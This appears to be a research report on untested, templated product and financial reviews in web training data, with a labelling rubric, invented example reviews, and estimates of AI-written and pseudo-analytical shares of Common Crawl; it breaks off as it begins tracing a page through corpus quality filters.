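# Templated pseudo-analysis in web training data and its effect on how language models judge

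## What templated pseudo-analysis is and how to recognise it

Templated pseudo-analysis is text that reads like expert evaluation but whose verdict does not depend on examining the thing evaluated. A typical example is a web page titled "The 10 best cordless vacuums" by a writer who never used one of them. Other pages rate shares, recommend books or rank accounting software this way. Language models learn to write largely from web pages, so they may learn from these how an evaluation sounds without learning that it requires examining the thing first. Whether this makes a model's own evaluations shallow and overconfident is an open question. No published study appears to have traced the effect from web pages to a finished model, so the evidence comes from research on related questions. Using that evidence requires a way to tell these pages from real reviews.

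A crawl is a large collection of web pages copied by a program that follows links. Common Crawl, a public archive of crawls, supplies most open training collections. Developers use a crawl to assemble a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a model first learns to predict the next word. They discard much of the crawl, and a quality filter is any automatic rule or model that decides which pages to keep. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training uses demonstrations, preferences and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. If a well-calibrated reviewer is 80% sure of each of a hundred claims, about eighty are right.

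### A test for the definition

Would the verdict have changed if the thing had been different? Suppose someone swaps the vacuum cleaner for another with the same name, price and specification sheet, but with a motor that burns out in a month. A reviewer who used the machine would now write a different review. A writer working from the box would not change a word. In symbols, a page is pseudo-analysis to the extent that

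P(praise | good product, same label) = P(praise | bad product, same label)

where "label" covers everything the writer can know without an examination, including the commission on a sale.

The test concerns how someone made the page, and a single page may not reveal that, because a writer who praises everything will sometimes be right. Some cases fall in between, such as the many pages that average buyers' star ratings from an online shop. Those ratings would fall if a product's motor burned out, so the verdict depends indirectly on the product. A page that openly reports the average is a summary of ratings. A page that presents the same average as "our experts' pick" is harder to classify, since no expert was involved. A labelling team needs a rule for such pages before it starts, and the simplest is probably to give them their own label.

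Pseudo-analysis and AI-written text overlap heavily, and people tend to confuse them, but each occurs without the other. Poorly paid writers can produce pseudo-analysis by hand, and a language model can write up a laboratory's real measurements in a text whose verdict depends on the object. Similarly, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) notes that readers can perceive human writing as "slop", the popular word for generic, low-quality machine text, and that plenty of AI writing does not strike them that way.

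Pseudo-analysis can be factually accurate. A reviewer who never tested a product may still copy its specifications correctly, while one who tested it carefully may misread a gauge. In that case, a fact-checker would find an error only in the second review.

The most troublesome false positives for detection software are legitimate texts in a fixed format. A laboratory's standard test report has the same headings and nearly the same sentences every time. Only the readings and the pass or fail result vary, but the readings come from measuring the object. A detector that looks for repeated wording will flag these reports along with pages from content farms, which are sites or groups of sites that publish cheaply produced pages in large numbers to earn search traffic, advertising revenue or referral fees.

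### The main kinds and who pays for them

Researchers have studied affiliate reviews more closely than other kinds of templated pseudo-analysis. The page links to a shop, which pays the page's owner a commission on clicks or purchases made through the link. The commission is the same whether or not anyone tested the product, and a reviewer who wants to test ten vacuum cleaners has to obtain all ten. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Google Getting Worse?* that readers already trust their search engine and extend that trust to a highly ranked affiliate that hasn't earned it. The affiliate then has more reason to invest in ranking than in reviewing. In the version that takes the least work, which Google calls thin affiliation, the page's owner copies the descriptions and even the reviews from the merchant. Affiliate links alone don't prove that a review is pseudo-analysis,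 since there are also good affiliate sites, and Google counts original reviews and rigorous testing among their features.

The program behind a stock page typically takes a share price, a price-earnings ratio and a few analysts' targets from a data feed, inserts them into prewritten sentences and picks a verdict by rule, for instance "bullish" when the price is above its 200-day average. The page looks like analysis because the wording changes with the numbers. But the rule uses only the price, while the text reads as a judgment of the business. These pages usually make money from advertising and brokers' referral fees. Publishers of market-size reports ("the global anvil market will grow 6.2% a year") instead use a free summary to advertise a long report that they sell.

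A publisher's blurb or an abstract, plus two or three existing summaries, is enough to write a page that summarises a book or paper and ends by calling it essential reading for anyone interested in the subject. The page would read the same even if the book's fourth chapter contradicted its second. It makes money from advertisements, subscriptions or a link to a bookshop.

People who write comparison pages often have a stake in one of the things they compare. Software companies publish "best of" lists with their own product in first place, and since about 2025 they have done so partly to get chatbots to recommend them. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a check by the search consultant Lily Ray on 100 searches for business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited a company's self-ranked list as a source, 83% did not recommend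 that company. The sample is small, and Rijo notes that Ray sells audits of this sort of problem. Self-ranked lists are still a very good example of templated pseudo-analysis, because the company knew the winner before it wrote the list.

Machine-written verdicts are the newest kind and can take the form of any of the others. Someone gives a language model a product's name and asks for a review. Each page costs almost nothing to produce, so it can cover its costs with very few visitors. Google objects to using generative AI to produce many pages that add nothing for users, but recommends it for research and for adding structure to original content.

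### From content farms to "scaled content abuse"

This kind of writing predates chatbots. The Los Angeles Times, in *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011), described content farms such as eHow as sites that generate articles based on popular searches to collect clicks. In the blog post *Google's decreasingly useful, spam-filled web search* (January 2011), a user who relied on Google for product research blamed the spam mostly on affiliate marketing and auto-generated "splogs", or spam blogs.

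Google responded on 24 February 2011 with the ranking change later known as Panda. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change lowered the ranking of sites that copied from others or added little of value, and it noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. It applied at first only in the United States. Google had just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own results. It did not use those blocks to build the change, but the change affected 84% of the several dozen domains people had blocked most. Demand Media, which owned eHow, said it had seen no material net effect on its content business, as eWeek reported in *Google Algorithm Change Targets Content Farms*.

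Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (May 2011) lists 23 questions that the company's engineers asked themselves about a page's quality. Some bear directly on pseudo-analysis, such as whether the page has original research or analysis, and whether its topics come from readers' interests or from guesses about what will rank. Many of the others are about presentation, including spelling, editing, the number of advertisements, and whether the article could appear in a printed magazine. A well-edited review of a vacuum cleaner that the reviewer never handled would do well on those.

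Google (2021) told reviewers to show evidence of testing, with pictures, audio or links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On Product Reviews Update* (2022) reproduces tweets from the following year in which Alan Kent of Google described the standard as whether a review contributes new information about the product. Kent wrote that testing a tyre on a machine would count, even if the reviewer never fitted it to a car, but that rewording the specifications from the tyre maker's website "adds nothing".

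Google's current policy against "scaled content abuse" dates from March 2024. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines the term as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. An earlier rule covered only automatically generated text. Google extended it to content made by people, or by people and automation together, because it could no longer always tell whether low-quality text came from automation alone. In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover the AI-written answers in its search results, as PPC Land reported, and in October it added a sentence calling it critical to fact-check AI-generated content by hand before publishing.

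Google's category of scaled content abuse only partly overlaps with templated pseudo-analysis. Google defines the category by purpose and volume, so it includes large amounts of keyword-stuffed text that give no verdict, but excludes a single, carefully written list in which a company ranks itself first. A data team that used a list of sites Google has penalised would therefore get a useful but skewed sample.

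### What a year of "best X" searches turned up

The study by Bevendorff and colleagues is the closest thing to a field survey of the affiliate kind. They took product categories from two public lists, removed those that make no sense for reviews (live animals, airplanes) and put "best" in front of the rest. This gave 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". Between August 2022 and September 2023 they repeatedly collected the top 20 results from each of Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same searches over ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages, using ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by their words alone.

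The researchers measured features of each page that a program can count, including the number of links to nine affiliate networks, the text's length and reading ease, its headings, and its type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. A low ratio means repetitive vocabulary. They identified reviews with a keyword rule on headings, which agreed with their own labels on 79% of a 200-page sample.

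| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages the rule classed as reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

Higher-ranked pages carried more affiliate links. The correlation between rank and the average number of links was -0.99, but it was calculated from twenty averages, and the researchers stress that it cannot predict where any one page will rank. Pages near the top were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive. Reviews with affiliate links had the lowest type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) of all. Looking through the pages, the researchers found that many were little more than lists of products with a bit of filler for each.

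They also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 sites from Startpage, one was an authentic review site, seven were review farms, which turn out low-effort lists and buyer's guides in bulk, and four were plain spam. Most of the rest were magazines and web shops. The two sorters agreed on 76% of sites, and most disagreements involved review farms. In seven cases they split over whether a site was a farm or a magazine, and in five over whether it was a farm or spam. Both were specialists who could see the whole site, so annotators working from one page of plain text will probably find it harder.

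Over the year, spam sites tended to disappear soon after Google updated its ranking, review farms lasted longer, and affiliate pages gradually returned between updates. Some spam sites had begun as apparently legitimate review pages and then switched to scraped Amazon listings. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the study "looked narrowly at product review content". That is a fair complaint about the study's title, but product reviews are the right content to examine for this report. A more serious limit is that none of the measured features shows whether anyone handled the product. Affiliate links show how a page earns money, and repetitive wording is a matter of style. Most corpus pipelines also keep only a page's text, so they lose the links, which are in its code.

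Pages with affiliate links are more than ten times as common in search results as in the crawl, so a person who judges the web by shopping searches will overestimate their share of a corpus. Even so, 2.35% of the 79 million English pages that the researchers analysed contain affiliate links, which is nearly 1.9 million pages, good reviews included.

### How far readers agree about bad text

If counting links and words cannot settle the matter, people have to read the pages, and they may not agree. The closest evidence on whether they would comes from Shaib and colleagues, who asked 19 people from fields including writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes text "slop". They grouped the answers into seven codes under three themes. Information utility covers relevance and density (how much substance there is for the length). Information quality covers factuality and bias. Style quality covers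 coherence, tone and structure, which includes repetition and templated sentences.

Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers to search questions, some written by people and some by models. They barely agreed on whether a text was slop overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between -0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. They agreed much more when highlighting the offending passages, with between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapping with another's. Agreement on the individual codes varied. Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to rare labels, was 0.75 for factuality and 0.55 for density but 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. Kappa was below 0.2 for every code, so even the higher AC1 figures depend on the choice of statistic.

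The researchers also gave the annotators' guide to three language models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models labelled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while the humans labelled about a third, and the models agreed with the human labels no more than expected by chance. The humans hardly agreed with each other, which weakens this evidence against the models. Newer models may do better.

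Annotators labelling pseudo-analysis should mark particular passages and answer narrow questions about them, since a general impression of quality is close to noise. The slop codes are inadequate as they stand because none of them covers whether the writer examined anything. A review of a product the writer never tested can still be dense, relevant, factually correct and pleasant in tone.

### A labelling rubric

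The rubric below turns the definition into five questions, each scored 0, 1 or 2, with 1 for anything in between. The first four correspond to items in Google's *Write high quality reviews*, a checklist that includes evidence of the reviewer's own experience, measurements, drawbacks based on original research, and comparisons with competitors. The fifth, on confidence, is not in Google's checklist. Nobody has yet tested the full rubric on annotators, so a team should measure how well its own annotators agree on a few hundred pages before relying on it.

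| Criterion | Score 0 | Score 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with the object | Everything could come from the box, the blurb or a data feed | Details that only use or reading would bring out |
| Specific, checkable claims | Adjectives | Figures or events that another person could check |
| Drawbacks that matter | None, or one that the next clause cancels | A fault that should send some readers elsewhere |
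| Comparisons that could have gone otherwise | Unnamed rivals, or the favoured product wins everything | A named rival wins on something |
| Confidence in proportion to evidence | Certainty throughout | Firm where there was a test, open about what nobody tested |

What counts as "contact" depends on the object. For a book, it might be an argument from the middle chapters that the blurb leaves out. For a company, it might be a footnote in the accounts that changes how the profit figure looks.

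Here are two invented reviews of the same imaginary vacuum cleaner. The first reviewer tested it.

> (1) We used the Halden V6 for three weeks in a flat with two cats. (2) On short carpet it picked up 91 of the 100 grams of sand we had spread; the older V5 got 84. (3) On a deep rug it stalled twice, and every few days we had to cut cat hair off the brush with scissors. (4) At full power the battery lasted 22 minutes; the figure on the box is 40. (5) On hard floors the cheaper Orrin 2 cleaned just as well. (6) We had only one machine and can't tell you how it will age.

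The second reviewer did not.

> (1) The Halden V6 is one of the best cordless vacuums on the market today. (2) Its powerful 150-watt motor and advanced cyclone technology make short work of dirt on any surface. (3) With up to 40 minutes of runtime, you can clean your whole home on a single charge. (4) Some users may find it slightly pricey, but the quality justifies the cost. (5) Compared with other vacuums in its class, the V6 really stands out. (6) Whether you have kids or pets, you can't go wrong.

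| Line | Tested review | Untested review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Contact: a start, though anyone can type it | Confidence: top marks for the product before any evidence |
| 2 | Specific claims: a test that others can repeat | Specific claims: the wattage is checkable but comes from the box |
| 3 | Drawbacks: bad news for owners of deep rugs or cats. Contact: no brochure mentions scissors | Specific claims: the maker's figure again, now as a promise |
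| 4 | Specific claims: a measurement that contradicts the maker | Drawbacks: a complaint that fits almost any product, cancelled at once |
| 5 | Comparison: a cheaper named rival draws level, and so wins on price | Comparison: no rival has a name |
| 6 | Confidence: says what one machine cannot show | Confidence: certain, for every household |
| Total | 10 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 |

The untested review gets its single point for the wattage. If the machine had a weaker motor but came in the same box, lines 2 to 5 of the tested review would probably all have to change, while the untested review could stay as it is. Line 3 of the untested review is not strictly false, either. "Up to 40 minutes" may be true on the lowest setting, and a fact-checker with the specification sheet would let it through.

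### Where the rubric fails

The worst weakness of scoring reviews on evidence of testing is that test results can be invented. Anyone can ask a language model for a review that mentions three weeks of use, two cats and 91 grams of sand, and the resulting text will score 10. Reviewers who know that Google looks for evidence of testing have a reason to supply it. Stock phrases about testing are already common in reviews, and Bevendorff and colleagues used "we've tested" in a heading as one sign that a page was a review, whether honest or not. A well-made fake can't be identified from its own text, but other pages on the same site may help. The same two cats may appear in four hundred reviews, a site with three named writers may publish thirty "hands-on" tests a day, or no product may ever get a poor verdict. It is therefore useful to sample several pages from each domain and score them together.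 Photographs would also help, but a text-only corpus has none.

The opposite error is to mark down terse experts. "Sent mine back. Hair gets into the bearing and the brush seizes" is more useful to a buyer than most long reviews, yet it scores nothing for comparison and little for confidence. Forum posts and mechanics' advice are full of such remarks, and a filter trained on raw rubric totals would discard them and keep longer pages that only imitate analysis. One remedy is to record a missing element as missing instead of scoring it 0, and to let strong evidence of contact outweigh the other rows. Fake pages would then pass more easily, since they contain invented evidence of contact. The right balance depends on which mistake does more harm in a given use. Annotators estimating prevalence from a hand-checked sample can use an "unclear" label, but a filter running over billions of pages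 has to keep or drop each one.

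## Estimating how much of a web crawl it makes up

Nobody has counted templated pseudo-analysis in a web crawl. Researchers have counted pages that language models wrote, and classifiers such as WebOrganizer sort pages by topic and format. Either kind of count can help, but getting from it to pseudo-analysis takes a further step. For counts of AI text, the step is

share of pseudo-analysis = a × x + (1 − a) × y

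where a is the share of pages that a model wrote, x is the share of those pages that are pseudo-analysis, and y is the same share among all other pages. Several teams have measured a, but nobody has measured x or y. If x and y happened to be equal, the sum would come to x whatever the value of a, and knowing how much of the web is machine-written would be no use at all. A count of AI text helps only to the extent that machine-written pages are pseudo-analysis more often than other pages. They probably are, because a model makes an unresearched review almost free. But the content farms of 2011 managed without one.

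One can use page formats to estimate how much of a crawl is pseudo-analysis by multiplying the share of pages that evaluate something by the share of those evaluations whose writer did not examine the thing being evaluated. A classifier can estimate the first share, but people have to read the pages to estimate the second.

### AI-written pages in Common Crawl

The most detailed count of AI text is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. It counted a page as AI text if a model had written or edited it. It excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words, and 58% of the pages in the archive were long enough. By August 2026, about 24% of these pages contained AI text, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew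 by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Eligible pages, August 2026 | Share with AI text |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On the most linked domains | 11.6% |
| On the least linked domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Developers measure training data in tokens (words or pieces of words), and long pages supply most of them. Judging by the last two rows, the AI share of a crawl's text is therefore probably higher than the AI share of its pages.

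To compare well-connected sites with obscure ones, the researchers ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site. They then split the ranking into six tiers. The top tier has only about 900 domains per crawl, including Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, so a simple random sample would contain few of its pages. The researchers therefore took every domain in the top tier and a random selection from each of the others, then drew random pages from each selected domain. Because this overrepresents the top tier, they estimated the AI share separately for each combination of tier, language, length and domain ending, and weighted each combination by its number of pages in the crawl.

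The two least linked tiers hold 70% of eligible pages and account for 79% of the growth since 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The AI count would include an "about us" page that the roofer had a chatbot write, even though the page doesn't evaluate anything. It would also miss pseudo-analysis written by people, such as a 2015 list of the ten best roofing nails whose writer hadn't handled any of them.

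### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

No detector is right every time, so the share of pages it flags differs from the true share. Its sensitivity is the fraction of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of human pages that it leaves alone. The flagged pages are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

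Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 12% of pages. The true share of AI text is then (0.12 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.57, or 15.8%. In a crawl of 10,000 pages, that would be 1,580 pages of AI text. The detector would flag 60% of those (948) and 3% of the other 8,420 (253), for a total of 1,201, or about 12%.

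When a detector looks for something rare, most of its flags can be false alarms. If only 2% of the 10,000 pages were AI text, the same detector would catch 120 of the 200 AI pages and wrongly flag 294 others, so 71% of its flags would be wrong. Pseudo-analysis may well be that rare in a crawl, so an automatic detector for it would need a very high specificity, and its makers would have to know that specificity precisely.

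Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on web pages from before 2022. Few of those pages contain AI text, so they treated nearly every flag as a mistake. Their main detector was Open Pangram, which the company Pangram trained on labelled human and machine text. They had set it to flag 1% of human text in test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. People who write pseudo-analysis by hand also use templates, so a detector may mistake their work for machine text.

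To estimate sensitivity, the researchers used collections of text known to come from models. They then used a statistical model to estimate both error rates and the AI share together. The published range for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, covers the uncertainty within that model but not the choice of model. After 2022, a rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the data alone are not enough to distinguish them. The researchers assumed that the detector's error rates shifted once, at the start of 2022. When they let specificity drift gradually instead, in a small trial, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on English pages. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Binoculars added very little, flagging only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram had flagged in the most recent crawls, so the 24% estimate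 depends largely on Open Pangram.

Old crawls contain plenty of pseudo-analysis, so a detector that flags a 2019 page could be correct. Its flags on pre-2022 pages therefore can't all be counted as false alarms. Anyone who builds a detector will have to measure false alarms on pages that people have labelled by hand.

### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In July 2026, 10% of the sampled pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, less than a third of the English figure above, which is from the same summer. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only 10% to 15% of the pages in a crawl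 carry such a date, and they aren't a random subset.

Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used Open Pangram, and much of the gap between their estimates of 10% and 32.8% comes from which pages they included. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages without much main text, while Pew Research Center describes no minimum length. If 58% of English pages are long enough to be included, and Open Pangram almost never flags short pages, then 32.8% of the eligible pages is about 19% of all English pages.

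The two teams also gave the detector different text. Pew used Common Crawl's text files, which keep all of a page's visible text, including menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main article first. They estimate that without this step, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. That range is entirely above Pew's 10%, though they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure.

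Different detector settings probably explain some of the remaining gap between the estimates. Pew chose its cut-off score to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector, and at that setting Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The other team's setting flagged 4.5% of old English pages, so it labeled pages as AI text more readily. Pew may also have included bilingual pages, which have a lower AI share.

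Correcting for detector errors explains less of the difference between the two estimates than one might expect. Pew reported the share of pages its detector flagged, without correction. If the detector missed as many as 40% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the formula would raise Pew's 10% only to about 15%. The fitted values in Visokay and colleagues' model imply that their detector caught over 90% of English AI pages, so correcting for misses raised their figure only slightly.

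The 32.8% figure is more relevant to someone with a training corpus, because corpus builders usually extract the main text and discard very short pages, as Visokay and colleagues did. Pew's 10% better describes the English pages in the crawl before cleaning.

### Whether fact-checking would notice an empty review

If AI text were making the web less accurate, fact-checking could show it without a detector for pseudo-analysis. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked for this loss of accuracy in a sample of pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, one per host. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's figure is also 35%, but the match is weaker support than it seems because the dates are a year apart, the populations differ,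 and both teams relied on detectors from the same company.

The researchers then tested, month by month, whether other features of the web rose along with AI text. Pages became more alike in meaning and more cheerful. The average similarity between AI pages was 33% higher than between other pages, and AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the rest. Factual errors showed no significant rise. Their correlation with AI text was slightly negative (−0.19), and with only 33 months of data it could easily be chance.

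The fact-checking method matters more here than the result. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, with instructions to skip opinions, predictions and vague statements. Fifty people then looked for evidence on the claims, and only claims that the evidence contradicted counted as errors.

The review of the Halden V6 vacuum cleaner, written without testing the machine, would do very well under this procedure, since its figures come from the maker and the model would skip its praise as opinion. If the reviewer had invented a three-week trial with two cats, the checkers would find no evidence either way and would not count the claim as an error. A web full of pseudo-analysis could produce no errors on this test, so the absence of a rise in errors is not evidence that pseudo-analysis is rare.

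The rise in positive sentiment fits a web with more pseudo-analysis, because reviewers who haven't used a product have no problems with it to report. But it also fits the upbeat tone of chatbots. The sentiment classifier was trained on tweets and given only the first 500 characters of each page, so it may have missed the reviews' verdicts. A more direct test would take products that an independent laboratory has tested, half of them good and half bad, and check whether a site recommends the good ones more often.

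### Whole sites of machine-written text

Content farms fill whole sites, so it is natural to classify by site. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites whose informational prose comes mostly from language models. It extracted the main text of many pages per site, removed pages that were short, full of fragments or mostly duplicates of other pages on the site, and scored 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars. A simple classifier then labelled the site using the 10th, 20th and so on up to 90th percentiles of those scores.

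Averaging over pages works well because a detector that misjudges one page in eight rarely misjudges most of the pages on a site. On sites of known origin, the method wrongly labelled 0.12% of human-written sites from 2014 as model-written and missed about 1.5% of the sites that the researchers had filled with model text. When it used one page per site instead of 15, it missed 15% of them.

He and Govindan then classified 117,069 sites from crawls between 2020 and July 2026 and found that 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in late 2022, 25.0% among those from early 2025, and 20.9% among the 2,839 from early 2026. The recent fall probably reflects better language models, whose text is harder to detect. When the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, the researchers generated 67 sites with it, and their Binoculars-based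 method classified all of them as human-written. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. The 20.9% is therefore a lower bound, and the failure to detect text from new models may also help explain why Binoculars contributed so little to Visokay and colleagues' count. Pangram's commercial detector recognised the new Wix text, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

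In the study's crawl sample, 79.6% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. The machine-written sites used subscriptions and newsletters less often, which suggests that they earn money from people who visit once. Pseudo-analysis can make money this way because a site earns its commission when a reader buys a bad vacuum cleaner on its advice, even if that reader never returns.

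The largest group that He and Govindan traced to one owner was 18 sites under a single Google advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject (one was about eggs) and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites held more than 290,000 posts in total. Many of these may be recipes or household tips with no verdict in them, but even if all were pseudo-analysis and a crawl collected every one, they would make up about one in 5,500 of its eligible pages. The group matters more for sampling than for its size, because a count of sites would include only 18 from this owner, while a random sample of pages may include the owner's work many times.

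### What annotations of training corpora add

Authorship labels leave out most of what a corpus builder wants to know about a page. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to label documents on 18 properties, and released the labels for more than three billion documents from widely used training corpora. Three of the properties are relevant to pseudo-analysis. Commercial bias is how much commercial interest affects a text's objectivity, reasoning indicators measure how much logical argument it contains, and information density is the amount of substance compared with repetition.

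One case study compared German text from FinePDFs, a corpus of text from PDF files, with German text from FineWeb-2, a corpus of web pages. FinePDFs had about twelve times as much content with analytical reasoning. The study rated 21.4% of the PDF documents as excellent in quality, against 2.4% of the web pages. Real analysis seems to be much scarcer on web pages than in reports and papers published as PDFs, so imitation analysis could make up a larger share of what looks like analysis on the web.

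Another case study covered six languages in FineWeb-2. The dataset's builders had processed all six in the same way, yet commercial bias and information density varied more between languages than the other properties. An estimate of pseudo-analysis for English may therefore not hold for German or Finnish. In a third case study, Idahl and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, an English web corpus. Even the "high" tier included documents that had thin content or were heavily or purely marketing.

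None of the 18 properties records whether a writer examined anything. A manufacturer's honest product page shows commercial bias, a stock page full of "because" and "therefore" may look like reasoning, and a skilful fake test is dense with detail. The evidence that the labels are accurate is also weak, because the researchers measured agreement with another model, Gemini 3 Pro, and not with people. Their largest model scored 0.78 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are still an easy way to find candidates for an annotator to check, such as pages with strong commercial bias, little substance and a confident recommendation.

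### A provisional range

The formula at the start of this section gives a rough range for English pages when filled in with the measured figures and some guesses. Estimating x and y requires knowing what kinds of site the pages come from. He and Govindan had a language model categorise 10,070 machine-written sites and 13,851 others. It classed 9.8% of the machine-written sites as affiliate sites and 29.1% as editorial sites, which publish articles, compared with 6.4% and 23.0% of the others.

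| Quantity | Low case | High case | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written share of pages | 10% | 32.8% | Measured, on different sets of pages |
| Pseudo-analysis on machine-written affiliate sites | 25% of pages | 100% | Assumed |
| Pseudo-analysis on other affiliate sites | 10% | 50% | Assumed |
| Pseudo-analysis on machine-written editorial sites | 0% | 20% | Assumed |
| Pseudo-analysis on other editorial sites | 0% | 5% | Assumed |
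| Pseudo-analysis on all other sites | 0% | 0% | Assumed |
| Pseudo-analysis as a share of English pages | 0.8% | 8.0% | Calculated |

In the low case, x is a quarter of 9.8% and y is a tenth of 6.4%, which gives 0.10 × 2.4% + 0.90 × 0.64% = 0.8%. In the high case, x is 9.8% plus a fifth of 29.1%, or 15.6%, and y is half of 6.4% plus a twentieth of 23.0%, or 4.3%. The result is 0.328 × 15.6% + 0.672 × 4.3% = 8.0%.

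The table depends on three more assumptions. It treats shares of sites as shares of pages, although affiliate sites may be larger or smaller than average. It treats AI-written pages as if they all came from mostly machine-written sites. It also assumes that He and Govindan's sites resemble the crawl, although some came from Bing searches, where commercial sites may be more common. The last assumed row is also certainly wrong, since software companies put self-ranked lists on their own sites.

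The range of roughly 1% to 8% is therefore a plausible estimate, and the true share could fall outside it. If 40% of pages on machine-written editorial sites were pseudo-analysis, rather than 20%, the high estimate would rise by almost two percentage points. Bevendorff and colleagues found shares of a similar size for affiliate pages (2.35%) and reviews (7%) in ClueWeb22. In an average crawl, the range would amount to somewhere between 5 million and 45 million English pages.

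In the low case, 70% of the pseudo-analysis is on pages not written by AI, and in the high case about a third is. Filtering a corpus with even a perfect AI detector would therefore leave a good deal of it in place.

### A sampling plan

A hand-labelled sample of a few thousand pages would replace all of these guesses. If the true share is about 3%, a simple random sample of 1,100 pages would measure it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. But annotators need several pages from each site to spot invented tests, and pages from one site tend to be alike. With five pages per site and a correlation of 0.5 between them (a guess that a pilot could replace), the sample has to be three times as large, or about 3,350 pages from 670 sites. If two annotators each spent three minutes on every page, they would need about 335 hours combined.

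Most of those pages would contain no evaluation, so it helps to first divide the crawl into pages that look evaluative and pages that don't. A team could do this using words such as "best", "review" and "vs" in titles, affiliate links in the pages' code, and the propella-1 label for commercial bias. The largest propella-1 model labels a million documents in about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. The team would then sample the evaluative-looking group more heavily and weight the results by each group's real size. Suppose that group is 10% of the crawl, and annotators find pseudo-analysis on 30% of its pages and 0.5% of the rest. The estimate is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 3.45%. The rest of the crawl needs a decent sample too, because an error of half a percentage point there would change the total almost as much as an error of five points in the evaluative-looking group. Within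 each group, the team should also sample by link rank, as Visokay and colleagues did, so that a few huge sites don't dominate the sample.

Annotators should apply the labelling rubric without seeing any detector's score, or their judgments will partly repeat the detector's. The team could then add a separate label for AI authorship, which would give the first direct measurements of x and y. The team should calculate the share twice, once counting all the pages marked "unclear" as pseudo-analysis and once counting none of them. If the two results are far apart, better instructions for annotators will improve the estimate more than a larger sample.

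The team should report the share of both pages and tokens, and label one sample from the raw crawl and another from the finished corpus.

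## What quality filters keep and what they discard

Quality filters discard most of a crawl, so templated pseudo-analysis can make up a much larger or smaller share of the finished corpus than of the crawl. Nobody seems to have tested whether the share rises or falls. But the builders of open corpora describe their filters in detail, and tracing a single page through those filters answers part of the question.

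The page is an invented 1,000-word article called "The 10 best cordless vacuums". Each of its ten entries resembles the review of the Halden V6 that was written without testing it.

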